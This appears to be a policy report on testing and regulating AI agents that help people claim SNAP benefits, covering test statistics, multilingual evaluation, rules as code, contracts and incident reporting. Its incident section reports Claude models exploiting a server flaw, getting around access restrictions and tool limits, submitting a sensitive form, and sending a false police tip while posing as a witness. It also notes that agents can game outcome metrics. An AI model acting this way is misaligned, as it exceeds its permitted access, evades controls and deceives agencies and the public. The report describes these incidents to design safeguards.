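| Required behavior | The agent stops, shows the full terms and the answers they cover, and leaves the signature to the user or her authorized representative | An employee answers within 10 minutes in office hours, or calls back by the next working day if she prefers. The agency passes on the conversation and extends any deadline that expires while she waits |
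| Evidence | The terms shown, the completed form, the time, and whether the user or the software signed | When she asked, when an employee answered, her language, and whether she gave up |
| Pass mark | No signature by the agent in 3,000 test runs, and a form ready to sign in at least 95% of them | At least 95% of all requests each month meet the time limit, in every language the agency serves |

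The trigger for the signing rule has to cover disguised signatures, such as a "Continue" button with "by clicking, you agree" in small print below it. The pass mark needs its second half because an agent that refused to help anyone would pass the first half by never signing anything. Some test runs should give the agent a reason to sign, such as a website that is about to time out when the user has stopped replying, or a user who types "just sign it for me." A test website can record whether the agent or the user clicked, so this rule is easier to test than advice, which a person or another language model has to grade.

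A laboratory test can show that a chatbot recognizes a request for a human in Spanish, but the agency has to measure in live use whether anyone answers, because that depends on the week's staffing. It also has to count the people who give up. In Missouri's call centers, callers gave up on more than half of calls. Suppose 1,000 people ask for a human, 540 give up, and an employee answers 440 of the other 460 within the ten-minute limit. If the agency counted only answered requests, it could report that it met the limit 96% of the time, although it did so for only 44% of the people who asked.

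### How many test runs are enough?

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) describes a simple formula for surgeons. If a complication has not occurred in *n* operations, its true rate is at most about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. By the same formula, an agent that never signs without authorization in 3,000 test runs has a true rate below about 0.1%. The exact minimum is 2,995 runs, the smallest *n* for which (1 − 0.001)ⁿ is below 5%. A rate just under 0.1% could still mean nearly 1,000 unauthorized signatures in a million applications.

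Good agents can also fail this test by chance. The table shows how likely agents with different true rates are to get through 3,000 runs without signing.

| True rate of unauthorized signatures | People affected per million applications | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 5% |
| 0.05% | 500 | 22% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 74% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 97% |

A developer whose agent fails the test will want to try again, but an agent with a true failure rate of 0.1% has a better than even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts. A standard should therefore require developers to report every attempt. It could also allow a few failures in a larger test, since one failure in about 4,700 runs, or two in about 6,300, supports the same claim as none in 3,000.

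The arithmetic assumes that the runs are roughly independent and resemble real use. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) treats these conditions as separate from sample size, and adds that the system must not have merely learned to pass the test. Repeating one case 3,000 times would show little about other cases. Suppose a tester runs 600 different cases five times each. If the agent always did the same thing on all five runs of a case, the test would contain only 600 independent observations, and a clean result would show only that the failure rate is below 0.5%.

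Repeating tests is still useful because agents are inconsistent. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers who had tested 14 models report that the same agent often gets different results on the same task. Rewording a request without changing its meaning can also make an agent fail. The researchers recommend repeating each task, varying the wording, and recording how serious each failure is. A standard could then set stricter limits for more serious mistakes, such as a maximum rate of 0.1% for unauthorized signatures, 1% for wrong answers about income, and 5% for a wrong choice of preferred language. Showing that an agent meets the last two limits would take only about 300 and 60 error-free runs, respectively.

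Carefully chosen cases can reveal more than a larger number of ordinary ones. In an illustration by Kaur, a test procedure makes 90% of unsafe systems fail and only 10% of safe ones. One clean run provides about as much evidence as 4,400 ordinary prompts provide about a failure rate of 0.1%. This is a reason for tests of benefits agents to include many cases in which the user doesn't respond and the page is about to expire. But the failure rate on those cases won't predict the rate among ordinary applicants, so a tester should report the two rates separately.

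All of these tests look for failures that someone has thought of. Before Propel's trial, few people would have written a rule against signing applicants up for paperless notices. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to decide when to stop looking for new kinds of failure. It builds on a method for estimating the chance that the next animal a biologist sees will belong to a new species. The classic estimate divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of observations. If 2,000 runs revealed nine kinds of failure, four of them only once, the estimated chance that the next run would reveal a new kind is about 0.2%.

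Testers who keep checking this estimate and stop when it looks good will sometimes stop too early. A method from Li and colleagues gives an upper limit that remains valid however often testers check. The researchers tried it on simulated data and records of coding agents, so nobody yet knows how many runs a benefits agent would need. Someone also has to decide which failures count as the same kind.

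A test may include too few cases to show whether an agent meets a standard. *AgentAssay* (2026) adds an "inconclusive" verdict for results that leave an agent's true pass rate uncertain. If a standard required 95% of people to reach a human in time, an agency where 97 of 100 did so would not yet have met it, because by the paper's method the true share could be as low as 92%. With 970 of 1,000, the agency would pass.

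Testing on this scale is affordable for a state. Vals AI lists Claude Opus 5 at $3.95 per test on its SNAP benchmark, so 3,000 tests would cost about $11,850. Tests that require filling in whole forms may cost more. Each test takes that model half an hour, but a tester could run 100 at once and finish all 3,000 in 15 hours.

### Results by group, and after every update

An average can hide a group that an agent serves badly. If 90% of test cases are in English and an agent gets 98% of those right but only 80% of the Spanish ones, its overall score is still 96%. Small groups also need their own samples. If 150 of the 3,000 signature tests were in Haitian Creole and the agent passed them all, that would only show that its failure rate among Creole speakers was below 2%. Making the 0.1% claim separately for five languages would take 15,000 runs, or about $59,000 at the price above. That is little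 for a state that may owe $100 million over its error rate, but a lot for a small nonprofit. The nonprofit could start with the languages its clients use most and state which ones it hadn't tested.

People also switch languages partway through a conversation. Guarino's *Using AI to help SNAP recipients diagnose and restore lost benefits* describes a real user who switched to Haitian Creole during a trial. The model continued in Creole, but a test has to check whether its advice remained correct.

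*Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) shows how to set up tests in many languages. It includes 100 agent tasks in each of 23 languages, and the researchers checked the logs to confirm that the prompts had reached the agents in different languages. A faulty setup could send every agent the same English prompt and still produce a complete table of results. A language model translated the tasks. That would be risky for SNAP, where confusing "family" with "household" can change the benefit.

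In the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), 18 organizations call for important tests to report results by race, national origin, sex, disability and familial status, among other characteristics. Their list of priority fields for new tests includes housing and health care but not public benefits. Tests for SNAP should also report results by household type, because the rules differ for students, older people and people with irregular pay. The disability results should cover applicants who use a screen reader or can only apply by phone. In a report that covers 20 groups, one or two will probably look worse by chance, so testers should run new cases for a group before concluding that the agent performs worse for it.

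Any of these results can improve or worsen when the developer updates the model. Princeton University researchers found that accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025 while reliability improved only slightly. An agent should therefore be retested after a change to its model, instructions or tools, and after a state redesigns its form. If the developer does only a few hundred runs after a small update, it can claim only what those runs support.

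The test can also change. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 62.1% on the first version of Public Benefits Bench, which Vals AI has archived, and 68.1% on the next. Under a rule that required "65% on Public Benefits Bench", the model would have failed on the first version and passed on the second, so a pass mark has to specify the version.

### A test set for SNAP

A test set for one program could start with invented households. In one household, a 67-year-old woman lives with her daughter, who has seasonal work, and a lodger who buys and cooks his own food. The user's first request is only "help me get food stamps." Each household would come with documents, a list of facts the user will give if asked, and the correct result.

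Some of the documents should contradict each other. The daughter's bank statement might show a deposit from an employer who isn't on the form, and the agent should ask about it rather than decide for itself which document is right. The simulated user should also leave out some facts unless the agent asks, such as the older woman's medical bills, which could raise the household's benefit. The user must not hint at the answer, which the one in Public Benefits Bench sometimes does.

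The agent would fill in a copy of the state's website, since testers can't submit thousands of false applications to the real one. The copy should time out after 15 minutes, as a real site may, and testers must update it when the state changes its form. Testers should keep complete transcripts as well as final answers. Princeton University researchers who examined transcripts from a customer service test found that the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds, which the final scores didn't reveal.

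Tax researchers are building something similar. *TaxBench* (2026), from Columbia University's DAPLab, tests whether agents request missing information and apply rules in the right order. In a tax-filing test, DAPLab links important fields on the return to the rules behind them, so a wrong number can be traced to the rule the agent misapplied. Claude Opus 5.5's error rate on the medical and dental deduction was 5.2 times its average. Linking fields to rules in the same way for SNAP would show whether an agent's mistakes came from one deduction or were spread across the rules.

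Some cases should test whether the agent knows about a recent change. *GT-FENG* (2026) compares models' wrong answers about benefits and taxes with the amounts that applied at other dates. An agent that gives last year's income limit needs newer information, which wouldn't necessarily help one that gives another state's limit. SNAP's income limits change every October, so a tester could ask the same question with dates in September and October. The answer key should also cite the rule behind each answer, as in the 30-question pilot that All Tech Is Human's *The Missing Ingredient in Government AI* describes.

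Test cases should be chosen for how badly models do on them and how much the person asking could lose, as well as for how often people ask the question. Only three of the 230 questions behind Vals AI's published scores are mainly about denials, and six are mainly about fraud. Models did worst on these two topics, and the person asking may have the most to lose, so a conformance test needs more questions on both.

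Developers will train their agents to pass whatever test cases they can see, so a standard could publish half of its cases as examples and keep the rest secret, replacing some each year. NIST offers a precedent. Bordoloi (2026) reports in *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* that the agency now tests models on hidden data, starting with image analysis.

General guidance on testing is less useful for agents than for models that answer questions. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) announced draft advice on testing language models. NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, left agent tests out of its best-practice document because they raise further problems, such as how to set up the simulated environment. In August, NIST released a draft framework for organizations that want to build their own tests,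 according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). A benefits test could follow that framework, but SNAP experts would still have to write the households used as test cases.

### Rules written as code

If someone writes the eligibility rules as software, a computer can work out thousands of correct answers, which experts can't do by hand. The Beeck Center's Digital Benefits Network has studied this approach, called rules as code, for US benefits since 2021, partly because agencies and developers otherwise duplicate the work of turning the same policy into software. One example of such software, PolicyEngine US, models federal income tax and the major benefit programs, according to the Digital Government Hub.

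A simplified SNAP rule might make a household ineligible if its monthly income is above the limit for its size, unless a member is disabled or aged 60 or over. A program can use this rule to generate one household with income $1 below the limit, another $1 above it, and a third $1 above it that includes a 67-year-old grandmother, along with the correct answer for each. When the limits change in October, someone updates one table and the program recalculates every answer.

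This method works only if the rules are coded correctly. If a programmer forgot the exception for older people, the test would fail every agent that applied it correctly. To catch such errors, two teams could code the rules separately and examine the cases where their programs disagree. Some rules are hard to code because they call for judgment, such as whether income is "reasonably certain" to continue. Test cases for these rules should accept more than one answer or require the agent to leave the question to a caseworker.

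An agent could also use the code to calculate benefits instead of relying on its language model. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) compared coded eligibility rules with eight language models, partly on invented laws that the models couldn't have memorized. On a real rule, the English language requirement for UK citizenship, every frontier model tested scored 100%, but the small GPT-5-nano scored 48.8%. An agency that uses a small, cheap model has more to gain from code. However, the coded side started from gold-standard rules, so the comparison doesn't measure how hard they are to write correctly.

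### Checking explanations against the law

Coded rules can also help check notices sent to claimants. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2026) presents a system that tests whether the reason given in a notice from CalFresh, California's SNAP program, can legally justify the decision. A language model turns the state's regulations and the notice's reasoning into logical statements. A program called a solver then checks whether those statements, the facts and the decision can all be true together. If they conflict, the system lists the rules involved.

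The researchers took 50 cases from published appeal decisions, ten each on income, residency, citizenship, resources and student status. They made a second version of each by reversing the outcome and keeping the explanation. In one case, a county had ended a man's benefits because his income, $2,678.41 a month, was over the limit for one person. The test used a limit of $2,082. The system accepted that explanation for ending his benefits but rejected it for approving them.

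It classified about 98% of the cases correctly, and all its errors concerned student status. It was weaker at identifying the rule involved. Its scores ranged from 0.51 for income to 0.83 for citizenship, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missing the right rule and naming irrelevant ones.

These results are promising but come from an easy test. A mistake like "Your income is too high, so we have approved you" is much more obvious than the mistakes in most faulty notices. The study did not test any notices known to be faulty, and its main test covered only decisions that rested on a single rule. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla describe the system as a proof of concept and note that it can't capture discretion or fully represent the law.

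The man's case also shows that a notice can pass this check and still be unhelpful. He testified that someone had told him his unemployment benefits wouldn't count as income. The notice, as the study quotes it, doesn't mention those benefits or any amount, so it couldn't have told him what the county had counted. A notice can also be legally consistent but based on a false fact, such as another woman's hotel job. An agency could use the system to hold back letters that contradict the decision, but it would need separate checks that each letter lists the facts used and that those facts match the evidence.

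### Bus timetables and bank data as models

Propel hopes a benefits standard can follow the example of two voluntary standards. One is the General Transit Feed Specification, which began in 2005 when TriMet, the transit agency in Portland, Oregon, worked with Google to put its timetables into an online trip planner. The format is a set of plain text tables of stops, routes and times. Agencies adopted it because they could produce the tables from data they already had and their buses would then appear in Google's trip planner. Other apps could use the same files too. A nonprofit, MobilityData, now helps the format's users agree on changes.

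Banks and financial technology companies launched Financial Data Exchange in 2018. Budgeting apps had been logging in with customers' bank passwords and copying the data. This created a security risk for banks, and the method stopped working whenever a bank redesigned its website. The new standard let customers give an app limited access without sharing a password. Both sides benefited, and the prospect of federal rules on access to bank data gave them another reason to agree.

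Benefits agents have the same password problem, so the bank data standard is the closer model. But the bank data and timetable standards mainly help software read information, while a benefits agent also makes statements that can cost its user money. A program can check that a timetable file has the right columns, but that kind of check won't show whether an agent guessed someone's income.

The incentives also differ. A transit agency wants more passengers, and a bank that blocks popular apps may lose customers. A state has no competitor for SNAP, and higher enrollment may cost it money. Banks and app developers could also negotiate for themselves, but applicants have no comparable organization to represent them. A group made up only of states and software companies could easily agree on rules that suit both and leave applicants to bear the consequences of mistakes.

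The lesson that still applies is to start with something small that also helps agencies. States could publish their document lists, deadlines and current rules in one shared format, which would expose no personal data and might reduce calls. An even smaller step is a text file that lists which pages language models should use and when they should refer people to a hotline. Vals AI found that Maryland was one of only two states and territories with such a file. Rules on consent and signatures will need more negotiation, because they determine who is responsible when something goes wrong.

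### Fixed rules or outcomes?

A rule that an agent must never sign for its user is easy to test, and it will still make sense when models improve. Other fixed rules may not last. CHAI's advice to send low-confidence cases to a person, for example, may not work well, because Princeton University researchers found that most agents can't predict which tasks they will get wrong. A rule based on something a tester can observe, such as a bank statement that contradicts the form, is more likely to stay useful.

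The alternative is to measure outcomes and let developers decide how to achieve them. For example, a standard could limit how many agent-assisted applications end in procedural denials. This would catch problems that nobody wrote a rule about. But results take months to arrive, and an agent can improve its figures by avoiding difficult cases.

Suppose agent A has a procedural denial rate of 4% on simple cases and 20% on complex ones, while agent B has 3% and 16%, so B is better at both. If 90% of A's users have simple cases but only half of B's do, A's overall rate is 5.6% and B's is 9.5%. A standard that compared only overall rates would favor A, and an agent could improve its score by turning away people with complex cases. Testers therefore have to compare similar cases and count the people an agent refuses to help.

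Fixed rules suit actions that are hard to undo or that should be the claimant's decision, such as signing a form, withdrawing an appeal or ending a benefit. Outcome measures suit accuracy, delay and completed renewals, where developers should be free to use better methods as models improve. Standards need both. If procedural denials rise among users of an agent that still passes every fixed test, the testers should examine those cases and add the failures they find to the next version of the test set.

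A one-page summary of the results may be more useful to the public than a full report. In *Impact Assessment Card*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) asked 235 people to write an email for or against a proposed AI system, using either a full report or a short card. Those with the card finished faster and wrote better emails. A card for a SNAP agent could show, for each language, how many people per 1,000 the agent entered a wrong income for, along with the test date and model version.

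## Who could enforce such standards, and with what powers?

A pass mark has an effect only if someone can act when an agent misses it. The table lists seven ways to do so. Most can be used against agencies and their suppliers, but few can be used against a company whose agent works for applicants.

| Means | Whom it reaches | What sets it off | What can follow | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Suppliers of an agency's agent | A breach or a failed test | Withheld payment, damages, termination | Indiana's claim against IBM |
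| Conditions on federal funds | State agencies | A broken program rule | Orders to correct it, lost funding | The Labor Department's 2015 finding against Michigan |
| SNAP quality control | States | Wrong payments in a sample of cases | A share of benefit costs | Every state, every year |
| Public auditors | Agencies | The auditor's own choice or a legislature's request | Published findings and recommendations | The UK's benefits department |
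| Consumer and data regulators | Companies, including makers of consumer agents | Misleading claims, unfair terms, misuse of data | Changed products or terms, fines | DoNotPay, Muse |
| Lawsuits | Agencies, sometimes suppliers | Harm to a claimant | Refunds, damages, court orders | Robodebt, MiDAS, Idaho |
| Certification | Developers that need or want the certificate | An application, an update or a failed retest | Loss of the certificate | Tax filing software |

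### Contracts

A contract is usually the quickest of these to use, because an agency can stop paying. The agency can also recover money. Stewart lists a case in which Indiana obtained $78 million from IBM, whose automated welfare system had caused mass wrongful denials. The money went to the state. An earlier administrative challenge to the same automation failed. The people who brought it had no access to evidence about the system.

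One agency may be too small a customer to get good terms from AI suppliers. In 2023 the city of San José had trouble getting some suppliers to disclose their training data and accuracy, and that November founded the GovAI Coalition so that agencies could make such demands together. *Improving How State and Local Governments Use AI* (Frueh, 2025) reports that more than 850 agencies have joined, nearly all of them local, county or state. The coalition publishes templates for supplier contracts, but each agency still has to insist on using them.

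For a benefits agent, the contract should give the agency the logs and test results, require a retest before each update, and let the agency suspend the agent immediately. It should also bar the supplier from using trade secrecy to keep evidence from a claimant. An agency could hold back part of the price, perhaps $200,000 on a $1 million contract like Nevada's, until the software met its pass mark on a blind sample of cases.

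However, the harm from a failed system can exceed its purchase price. Michigan abandoned a $47 million fraud detection system, paid $20 million to settle one class action and spent another $78 million on a replacement, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making*. If a contract had capped the supplier's liability at the purchase price, the state would still have borne more than half of the $98 million in later costs.

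A White House memo of April 2025, M-25-22, directs federal agencies to include terms on data use, monitoring and supplier lock-in in their AI contracts, but it does not bind states buying software for SNAP. Purchasing rules also may not cover tools that agencies use without buying them, such as a free pilot from an AI developer. The Federation of American Scientists therefore recommends that states review partnerships and donated products as they would purchases. New York's LOADinG Act avoids this problem by regulating use. State agencies there need legal authority to use an automated decision-making system and must publish an assessment of its effects.

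### Federal money and error reviews

Conditions on federal money bind a state whether it bought, built or borrowed its agent. If a state breaks SNAP's rules and doesn't correct the problem, USDA can withhold some of what it contributes to the state's running costs. That threat has weakened because the federal share of those costs has fallen from half to a quarter. A state that spends $200 million a year running SNAP now has $50 million at risk, down from $100 million.

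Medicaid offers more leverage. The federal government normally pays 90% of the cost of building a state's eligibility system and 75% of the cost of operating it, so few states could afford to ignore a rule that their software must pass a conformance test. If an agent failed, the federal government could withhold funding for that agent only, because claimants will wait longer if the office loses staff. Any such condition needs a firm legal basis, which the SNAP automation memo may lack. Regulators would also need to act promptly. The Labor Department did not rule against Michigan's automatic fraud findings until three months after the state had stopped making them.

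SNAP's quality control reviews already cover mistakes by AI agents that households or states use, because a wrong payment counts as an error whether the household or the state caused it. But only the state pays for a high error rate. If Meta's Muse misread an income question for thousands of users in one state, that state's error rate could rise into a band where it has to pay more, and Meta would owe it nothing.

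Reviewers could start recording whether an agent helped with each case they sample, and which agent it was. A single state's sample would be too small to judge a product. Federal reviewers examined 428 cases in Wisconsin. If agents had helped with a tenth of them, an error rate of 10% among those 43 or so cases would have a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. If agents had helped with the same share of cases in fifty states, with 300 cases sampled in each, there would be 1,500 agent-assisted cases and the standard error would fall to 0.8 points.

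### Auditors

An auditor can investigate a system that nobody has complained about. For its October 2026 report, the National Audit Office studied six examples of innovation at the Department for Work and Pensions, which serves about 23 million people. The office also keeps a public tracker of every recommendation it has made since April 2019. It can embarrass a department that ignores its advice, but it can't switch off an AI agent.

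Audits also have to come early. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a first evaluation no later than two years after a state starts using a system. An evaluation at that deadline would have come too late for MiDAS, which made automatic fraud findings for 22 months before Michigan stopped them. If an agent recommends ending benefits in 600 cases a week, an auditor could check a random 300 of the first month's cases. That would measure a 10% error rate to within about 3.4 percentage points, early enough to prevent most of the harm.

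### Lawsuits and the evidence they need

Lawsuits have produced the largest repayments to claimants so far, but they come after the harm is done and depend on records that the agency holds. Stewart classified 30 of the 168 disputes over algorithmic decisions as government benefits disputes. The table shows the outcomes of those 30, grouped by how much evidence the challengers obtained.

| Access to evidence | Challengers succeeded | Challengers failed | Ongoing |
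|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Partial | 8 | 0 | 6 |
| None | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The only success without evidence came from politics. California reversed mass lockouts of unemployment claimants after a public outcry and pressure from legislators.

These counts are less decisive than they look. Only three cases without evidence have ended, and lawyers may turn away people who have none. One researcher coded all the cases. Some of the 30 cases aren't about benefits, including one on British exam grades, two on the Post Office's faulty accounting software and one on New York City's hiring law. A "success" can also come very late, as it did in the cases on Robodebt and Idaho's disability budgets.

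Another of Stewart's comparisons is more relevant to notices. Among all the resolved cases in which challengers had evidence, they won 94% of the time whether the organization had explained its decision in detail or not at all. Four challengers got a detailed explanation but no evidence, and all four lost. The number of cases is small, but the results support giving claimants the underlying record as well as a well-written letter.

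Stewart proposes a new right that would let people get evidence without a lawsuit. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, a person could submit up to 50 altered versions of her own case to a test copy of the software and see whether the result changed. The organization would have to run these tests on the version that made the decision and keep its logs for three years. If it had deleted that version, the presumption would favor the person. She wouldn't see the code, but she could choose what to test instead of relying on an explanation whose contents the organization chose.

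An agent matched Maria Cole to another woman's hotel job. She could resubmit her case with a different date of birth, and if the agent still assigned her the job, she would have evidence that it was matching on names alone. Most people would need help to think of such a test, so Stewart suggests a standard set of 10 to 15 checks and publicly funded testing services.

Stewart's proposal would need changes before it suited benefits. It sorts decisions into three tiers of access, none of which mentions benefits. For fraud detection, access would go through licensed representatives or regulators, to keep cheats from learning how to avoid being caught. People accused of fraud through MiDAS would therefore have needed an intermediary to get access.

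Language models also make testing harder because their results can vary even when the case stays the same. If an agent reached a different answer in 5% of identical reruns, someone who tried 15 irrelevant changes would have a 54% chance of seeing at least one different result even if none of the changes had any effect. Testers would therefore have to rerun the unchanged case several times for comparison. They would also need the documents and database records as they stood on the day of the decision, since an agent that searches for evidence may find something different a month later.

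### Reaching a developer without a contract

A state can bind the supplier of its own agent by contract, but it has no contract with Meta when a Muse user opens the state's benefits website. The user does have a contract with Meta, but the company wrote the terms, which could prevent her from suing in court. Two of Stewart's employment cases failed because Uber and Lyft drivers had to take their disputes to private arbitration.

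Consumer regulators can act against a developer without having a contract with it. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission reached a $193,000 settlement with DoNotPay, which had falsely advertised a "robot lawyer." Deception is fairly easy to prove when a company has promised too much, but it would be harder to pursue a developer that promised little and whose agent guessed people's incomes. The commission can also act against unfair practices that cause substantial harm consumers can't reasonably avoid, and an invented answer that the user never saw might qualify.

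British regulators acted before Muse reached the UK. On October 30, the regulators for competition and consumer protection (CMA), finance (FCA), data protection (ICO) and communications (Ofcom) explained how existing law applies to personal AI agents and how they would work together, in *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026). On November 16, they sent ministers a joint letter setting out what they expected of companies (DRCF, 2026). *Latest Agentic Score* (Loosemore, 2026) quotes their complaint that companies' engagement "has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators."

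The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out expectations for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. The News International's *Meta’s Muse launch in Britain puts AI agents under UK regulatory spotlight* (2026) reports that a company can't escape financial rules by calling itself a technology provider. Those rules could cover an agent that gave financial advice or made payments, but probably not one that only filled in a benefits claim.

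Meta changed Muse's terms of use in talks with the CMA before the November launch, according to Radar Digital's *Meta Muse arrives in the UK after changes required by the CMA* (2026). In the ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026), its chief executive, Paul Arnold, described a voluntary scheme under which Meta will let the regulator monitor the product and report to it. He also said the ICO had told Meta before the launch that users and the wider public must be able to understand and control how Muse uses their data. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) reports that ten AI developers changed their data practices after ICO scrutiny. On agents, the ICO's Richard Nevinson said that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance."

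So regulators can influence a consumer agent before anyone has complained about it. But the CMA hasn't disclosed which clauses Meta changed, so a benefits office can't tell whether the changes help claimants. Universal Credit claimants also can't look up what Muse may do with their claims. Loosemore points out that the four regulators watching Muse mainly protect consumers, not citizens using public services, and that to his knowledge nobody senior in the UK government has published a position on agents that use those services.

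Benefits agencies could fill part of the gap by setting conditions for using their websites. To have its agents use a declared route, an operator would register, name a contact, pass the conformance test for the actions it wanted to offer, and agree to report incidents. If it broke the terms, the agency would stop accepting its signatures. One registration could serve every state.

The IRS already has such powers over companies that file tax returns electronically. They must apply for authorization, their software must pass the agency's tests, and the agency can suspend them. In 2015, Intuit therefore had to send tax returns through a tested channel, but it could still fax SNAP offices forms full of symbols. An independent body could test and certify AI agents for benefits, provided that each certificate applied to a particular version and lapsed after a major update. The states should assign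 the testers, because testers whom developers choose and pay have a reason to pass their products.

Suspending an operator can hurt its users. If a state blocked a product while 5,000 people were using it to apply for benefits of $240 a month, and each took ten days to file another way, they would lose $80 each, or $400,000 in total. The state should therefore keep the date each person started applying and let them finish by hand.

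Registration also can't cover agents that log in with their users' passwords. Legislators would have to impose duties directly on the operators of those agents, for instance by requiring them to compensate users for losses caused by answers their agents invented, however the agents accessed the website. Individual users rarely have enough money at stake to sue, so a regulator or state attorney general should be able to enforce these duties on their behalf.

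### What an incident report should contain

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes four kinds of behavior by its Claude models on outside systems. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House, but named none of the organizations, partly because they asked it not to.

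The Philadelphia police have spoken publicly about their case. On July 18, Claude sent a false tip about an unsolved homicide through the department's website, and the tip went to a spam folder, according to Wilson's *AI-generated homicide tip to Philadelphia police went to spam folder* (2026). *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026) reports that the model posed as someone with knowledge of the killing. Anthropic told the police 81 days after the tip, on October 7 (CBS News, *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, 2026).

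Anthropic considers the real-world impact of all these cases minimal. In Philadelphia the spam folder helped limit the impact, but a benefits office won't dismiss as spam a report of higher income sent from a claimant's own account. If a false report ended a SNAP benefit of $240 a month and nobody corrected it for 81 days, the household would lose about $650. A reporting duty that applied only after proven harm would also have failed to cover the police tip.

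Companies may not find every incident the first time they look. In July, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to outside systems, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts. In August it came across a fourth case, from January, in transcripts that its search had missed. It then searched 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). By then, a company that kept its logs for only six months would have deleted the ones from January.

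A duty for SNAP could look like this, with the numbers as examples:

| Part of the duty | Possible rule |
|---|---|
| Who reports | The operator of an applicant's agent, and the state for its own agents |
| What counts | Any statement, signature or record change that nobody authorized, even without known harm, or the same error in five or more cases |
| Deadline | Three working days after discovery, or one if a payment could stop |
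| Contents | Case references, times, the exact text submitted, the product and model version, and the number of people affected |
| Follow-up | A search of earlier logs for the same fault and a message to everyone affected, within 30 days |
| Records | Logs kept for at least three years |
| Publication | A summary that names the product, without security details until the agency has fixed the flaw |

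If the reporting deadline starts only when a company discovers a problem, the company has a reason not to look, so the rule should also require regular searches. Reports should go to USDA, which could warn every state. Caseworkers should also be able to report suspicious forms to USDA.

### Voluntary or binding?

Voluntary rules can take effect quickly. Meta agreed to the ICO's monitoring scheme without any new law, while Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) criticizes the UK government for missing a November 14 deadline to respond to a parliamentary report on AI and human rights. Developers can also revise a voluntary standard as soon as a better method appears.

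But a company that joins voluntarily can also leave, and the companies that can send the most staff to drafting meetings will have the most influence on the standards. Legal aid groups, claimants and caseworkers should therefore hold at least half the votes and receive funding to attend, and a public body should set the pass marks.

Binding rules can also favor large companies, because testing costs the same however many people use a product. Firms told the DRCF that UK privacy requirements take time to navigate, and that small organizations especially need guidance. For SNAP, the signature test in five languages would cost about $59,000. Four retests would cost $118 per person for a nonprofit that helps 2,000 people a year, and 24 cents per person for a company with a million users.

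Exempting small organizations would lower their costs but leave their clients with less protection. Basing the requirements on what an agent can do would be better, since an agent that can't submit a form doesn't need a signature test. A nonprofit that uses a certified product without changing it could rely on the developer's test results, and public money could pay for tests of the agents that nonprofits build themselves.

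Legal force is most needed for rules that companies have a commercial reason to avoid, such as requirements to report their own incidents and to compensate people for answers their agents invented. Standards for data formats and review screens can stay voluntary, because developers gain from getting them right.
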